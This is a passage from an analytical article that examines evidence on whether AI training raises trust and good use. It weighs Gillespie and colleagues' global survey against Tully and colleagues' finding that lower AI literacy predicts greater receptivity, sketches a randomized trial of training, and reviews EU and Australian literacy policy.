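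People's jobs could also affect both whether they get AI training and how much they benefit from AI. Between 72% and 85% of employees in information technology, media and finance used AI regularly at work, compared with 43% to 47% in government, healthcare and transport. A company that gives its programmers an AI coding tool will probably train them to use it. Those programmers would then report training, frequent use and better performance, even if the course taught them nothing. Enthusiasm could have a similar effect, since people already excited about AI are more likely to sign up for courses and to notice its benefits.

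Income could also help explain why trained people trust AI more, because high earners are much more likely to have had training and are more willing to trust AI (69%, compared with 45% of middle earners and 32% of low earners). But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that income explains only part of the difference. If trust depended solely on which of the three income groups people belonged to, about 50% of trained people and 44% of untrained people would trust AI, a gap of six points rather than the actual 23. The same calculation for emerging and advanced economies gives a gap of about three points. These categories are broad, and several such differences could add up, but neither income nor type of economy seems to explain most of the gap by itself.

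An experiment that trained some people and not others would best separate these explanations. The 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024 allow a weaker test. If greater knowledge were a major cause of trust, trust should have held up better in countries where knowledge rose.

Willingness to rely on AI did not consistently rise where self-rated knowledge rose. In Brazil, knowledge rose, but average willingness to rely on AI fell from 5.0 to 4.4 out of 7. In South Korea, knowledge fell, and willingness stayed at 4.1. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the two changes was about −.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few countries. Many other things changed in those two years, including people's first-hand experience of chatbots making things up, so this comparison could easily have missed a small positive effect of knowledge.

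## Her case for AI education, and evidence from tests and trials

Gillespie recommends more AI education, although her survey cannot show that training changes attitudes or habits. In *Australia’s distrust in AI spurs calls for greater governance*, O'Neill (2025) quotes her calling AI literacy a "cross-cutting enabler", a phrase from the study. She also calls literacy an important foundation for building trust, and wants people to gain it through "accessible training, workplace support, and public education".

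A policymaker can pay for a short course without proof that it works, because it costs little and is unlikely to do much harm. The evidence matters more when a government makes training legally required or an employer relies on it to prevent mistakes.

### What she asks for

Gillespie and colleagues make seven recommendations to policymakers, one of which is public AI education. Most of the others concern regulation, which fits their finding that trust is more closely linked to institutions than to literacy. They also want education to cover the law. Most respondents did not know of any laws or government policies that apply to AI, so the team asks governments to explain the rights people already have, including the right under the European Union's AI Act to know when they are interacting with certain AI applications, such as chatbots.

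The team recommends that employers train staff in responsible use and have an AI strategy, clear policies and oversight of how staff use AI. It suggests building guidance into onboarding, project work and performance reviews, and making staff feel safe enough to say when they have used AI. Among employees who use AI, 61% had avoided revealing it, and 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Managers can't correct habits they don't see, and a short list of permitted tools might clear up what is allowed without a training course.

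Lockey and Gillespie say training should cover when to use AI, how to use it effectively and responsibly, and how to verify its output before passing it on. They advise employees to check facts and test code as an editor would, and to be open about their use of AI when the stakes are high. One of their examples is Deloitte Australia, which apologised in October 2025 for AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the federal government.

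Their article concerns "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. They cite a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of US workers said they had received some from colleagues in the past month. Each instance took almost two hours to sort out. If those estimates are roughly right, careless use of AI harms colleagues as well as the person responsible, which gives employers a reason to train even staff who are content with how they use it.

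Gillespie and colleagues tell education providers that banning AI is not viable. They want curricula that teach students to question and verify AI output while still developing skills such as teamwork and ethical reasoning. They also suggest assessing students through oral exams and problems solved in class. Only half of the students surveyed said their institution gave them access to training and resources on responsible AI use. When asked about critical thinking in their education, 36% said AI had reduced it and 37% said AI had increased it.

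The team also says AI education should start early. The survey offers little evidence for this, because every respondent was an adult and only 5% were students.

KPMG has a commercial interest in such advice. In Melbourne Business School's press release, KPMG International's global head of AI follows the findings with a mention of the firm's own "Trusted AI approach". The recommendations are fairly conventional, and an employer could carry out most of them without hiring a consultant.

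### Well-calibrated trust

Gillespie's stated aim is well-calibrated trust, which means relying on an AI system as much as its abilities, limits and safeguards justify. Her team writes that high levels of trust and use "are not simply end goals", and cautions against treating low trust in advanced economies as a deficit. In those countries 39% of people trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging economies. The team calls this lower trust "appropriate rational caution", given the state of regulation and people's limited AI literacy.

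The team does not think the higher trust in emerging economies is blind optimism, because people there report harms much as others do but experience more benefits. The team still warns that high trust can lead to overconfidence.

This aim doesn't fit easily with the idea of literacy as a foundation for building trust. A course that taught people how often chatbots invent references might make some of them trust AI less. The course would have succeeded if the goal was calibrated trust, but a survey like Gillespie's would record a fall in trust. The survey can't measure whether the systems people have in mind deserve their trust.

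The same problem affects the team's account of the two years after ChatGPT's release. Employees' trust in AI at work fell meaningfully in 10 of the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, including Brazil, where it fell from 77% to 56%. Gillespie and colleagues think experience of AI's errors probably prompted "a healthy recalibration". That is plausible, but AI tools also improved during those years, so some people may have lost trust just as AI became more trustworthy. Average self-rated knowledge did not change over the same period, so if the team is right, people learned when to doubt AI by using it but did not feel any better informed.

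### Training and policies at work

Among employees whose organizations use AI, about half in advanced economies and about 70% in emerging economies said their employer provides training in responsible use. Employees in advanced economies were also less likely to say there were policies and practices to govern responsible use (50% versus 65%) and that safeguards were adequate (55% versus 71%). These figures are generous because they include people who only "somewhat" agreed.

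Only two in five employees overall reported a policy on generative AI, including 34% whose organization had a policy guiding its use and 6% whose organization banned it. Another 41% said there was no policy, and 19% didn't know. Some of those who didn't know may work for employers that have a policy but haven't told staff about it. In Australia, 30% reported a policy, according to HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*.

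The UK is among the advanced economies where at least 60% of employees in organizations that use AI reported strong support for responsible use, yet only 27% of UK adults had ever had any AI training. These figures cover different groups, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that employers' support often doesn't include a course.

Employees' ratings of support for responsible AI use fell between 2022 and 2024 in 9 of the 17 countries. The largest drop was in Finland, where the share reporting support fell from 52% to 41%. Far more organizations used AI by 2024, and the new adopters probably had less training and fewer rules. They could have lowered the average even if every earlier adopter kept or improved its programme.

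Gillespie and Lockey write in *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns* that a lack of training, guidance and governance "appears to be fuelling" complacent use. The survey only partly supports this, because complacent use was more common among trained employees, and uploads of sensitive information were more common where a policy or ban existed.

Gillespie and colleagues conclude from the uploads that bans may not work and that policies need education alongside them. They have good reason not to blame the policies, since organizations where staff use AI heavily are more likely both to write rules and to see them broken, which can make a helpful policy look harmful. But heavy use can also make a training course look helpful when it has no effect.

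### Tested knowledge and interest in AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) measured what people know about AI, instead of what they think they know, and reached a very different result. Using cross-country data and six further studies, it found that people with lower AI literacy are typically more receptive to AI. The researchers also found in four separate surveys that most people expect the opposite.

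The ARF's *Lower AI literacy predicts greater receptivity to AI, this study finds*, a summary for the advertising industry, defines AI literacy as a person's objective knowledge about AI and receptivity as a consumer's interest in having AI complete tasks. The negative link between the two held across many measures of receptivity, so it doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers worded one question.

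Tully and colleagues tested several explanations for why people with lower literacy were more receptive to AI. They report that these people were more likely to see AI as magical and felt awe when it did things that seem to require uniquely human qualities. Writing a poem might be such a task, while adding up a column of figures would not. As this explanation predicts, the link between literacy and receptivity changed for tasks that people don't assume need human qualities. Believing that AI was more capable or more ethical, or fearing its effect on humanity less, did not explain the link.

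This seems to contradict Gillespie's finding that people with more AI literacy trust, accept and use AI more. But the findings concern different outcomes, and someone can be receptive to AI without especially trusting it. A person charmed by a chatbot may want it to write her wedding speech but refuse to give it her bank details. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gillespie also linked literacy to use, and using AI is close to wanting it to do things.

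How each team measured literacy probably matters more. People who overrate their knowledge count as literate in Gillespie's survey but as illiterate on a test. If they are also enthusiastic about AI, they would strengthen the positive link in her data and the negative one in Tully's. Specialists who underrate themselves and are no longer impressed by AI would have the same effect.

Both results could even come from the same people. Suppose self-rated literacy has a correlation of a with test scores and b with trust. The correlation between test scores and trust must then lie between

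ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If self-rated literacy correlated fairly strongly with test scores (a = .7) and modestly with trust (b = .3), test scores could correlate with trust at anything from −.47 to .89. A positive correlation between self-rated literacy and trust is therefore weak evidence that tested knowledge also correlates positively with trust.

The comparison between countries raises a similar problem. In Gillespie's survey, people in emerging economies rated their AI knowledge higher and trusted AI more, whereas Tully and colleagues' cross-country data link lower literacy with more receptivity to AI. Gillespie's three-question awareness check is too short to settle which countries know more. Adding a proper knowledge test to her next survey could show whether the positive links she found still hold when knowledge is tested, and how much people in each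 country overrate what they know.

The two teams also draw different practical lessons. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies might benefit from aiming their marketing at people with lower AI literacy, and warn that efforts to demystify AI could reduce its appeal. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) points out that playing up the "magic" may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. Because Gillespie wants trust to be accurate, a loss of appeal that came from better understanding should be acceptable to her. A government that funds AI education mainly to speed up adoption would welcome it less.

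### What a trial of training has to measure

Tully and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing people who already differ in AI literacy. Teaching people about AI might not make them resemble those who studied it out of interest years ago. Gillespie's evidence for training has the same limitation, and neither of the two articles she wrote with Lockey cites a trial of AI training.

A randomized trial would give some people an AI course and others an unrelated course or nothing, then have everyone do the same tasks with an AI tool that is sometimes wrong. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in income, job and enthusiasm.

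A course could appear to work or not depending on which outcome is measured. Suppose Marta, the invented bookkeeper, gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows how two imaginary courses might change which answers she accepts.

| Marta's situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course, accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
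| Course that makes her warier of every answer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Course that teaches her to check | 76 | 4 | 80 |

If a trial counted only the wrong answers Marta accepted, both courses would look successful, although the first makes her throw away half of the good answers. If it measured only her willingness to rely on AI, both courses would reduce it, and researchers who aimed to build trust might judge the better course a failure. Researchers therefore need to record how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones, and how long the work takes, since checking 100 answers may take Marta more time than the chatbot saves her.

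Asking people to rate their own literacy before and after the course would allow a comparison that Gillespie's survey lacks, between how literate people think they are and how many errors they catch. If their ratings rose but they caught no more errors, the course would have increased their confidence without improving their skill. Such a course could raise the percentages in a survey like hers without making workplaces safer.

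### What governments have done

The EU's AI literacy requirement took effect shortly after Gillespie's team finished collecting survey responses. *Helping citizens understand AI*, published by data.europa.eu, explains that from February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organizations that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, taking account of their technical knowledge, their experience and the setting in which they used AI. The survey's figures for European workplaces therefore describe conditions just before the requirement applied and cannot show whether it made a difference.

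The EU has since softened the duty. The European Commission proposed removing the direct obligation on organizations, with the Commission and member states encouraging literacy instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament rejected that in March 2026 and proposed requiring organizations to "support" literacy. The final law closely follows Parliament's wording, and the change came into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the new version as an obligation of means, which requires organizations to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result.

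Organizations must still take measures to develop their staff's AI literacy, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. A small firm therefore does not have to prove what each employee knows. However, regulators may end up counting courses, much as Gillespie's survey does, without learning what the courses achieved.

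Australia has relied on voluntary training. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan*, published in December 2025, includes an action to "support and train Australians". On its page *Spread the benefits*, the government says that under the plan it is supporting lifelong learning, embedding digital literacy across education and addressing gaps in digital literacy that could deepen inequality. According to Digital Watch's *Australia launches national AI plan to drive innovation*, the digital skills programmes aim to raise AI literacy in schools, community organizations and TAFEs (public vocational colleges).

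The Australian Government has also announced free AI training for a million people, through a short course from TAFE NSW and the National AI Centre. Being free removes one obstacle, but the course may mostly attract people who are already keen, since Australians have so little interest in learning about AI. Its size would make it well suited to a trial. The government could admit some applicants in random order, then compare how well early starters and those still waiting catch an AI tool's mistakes.
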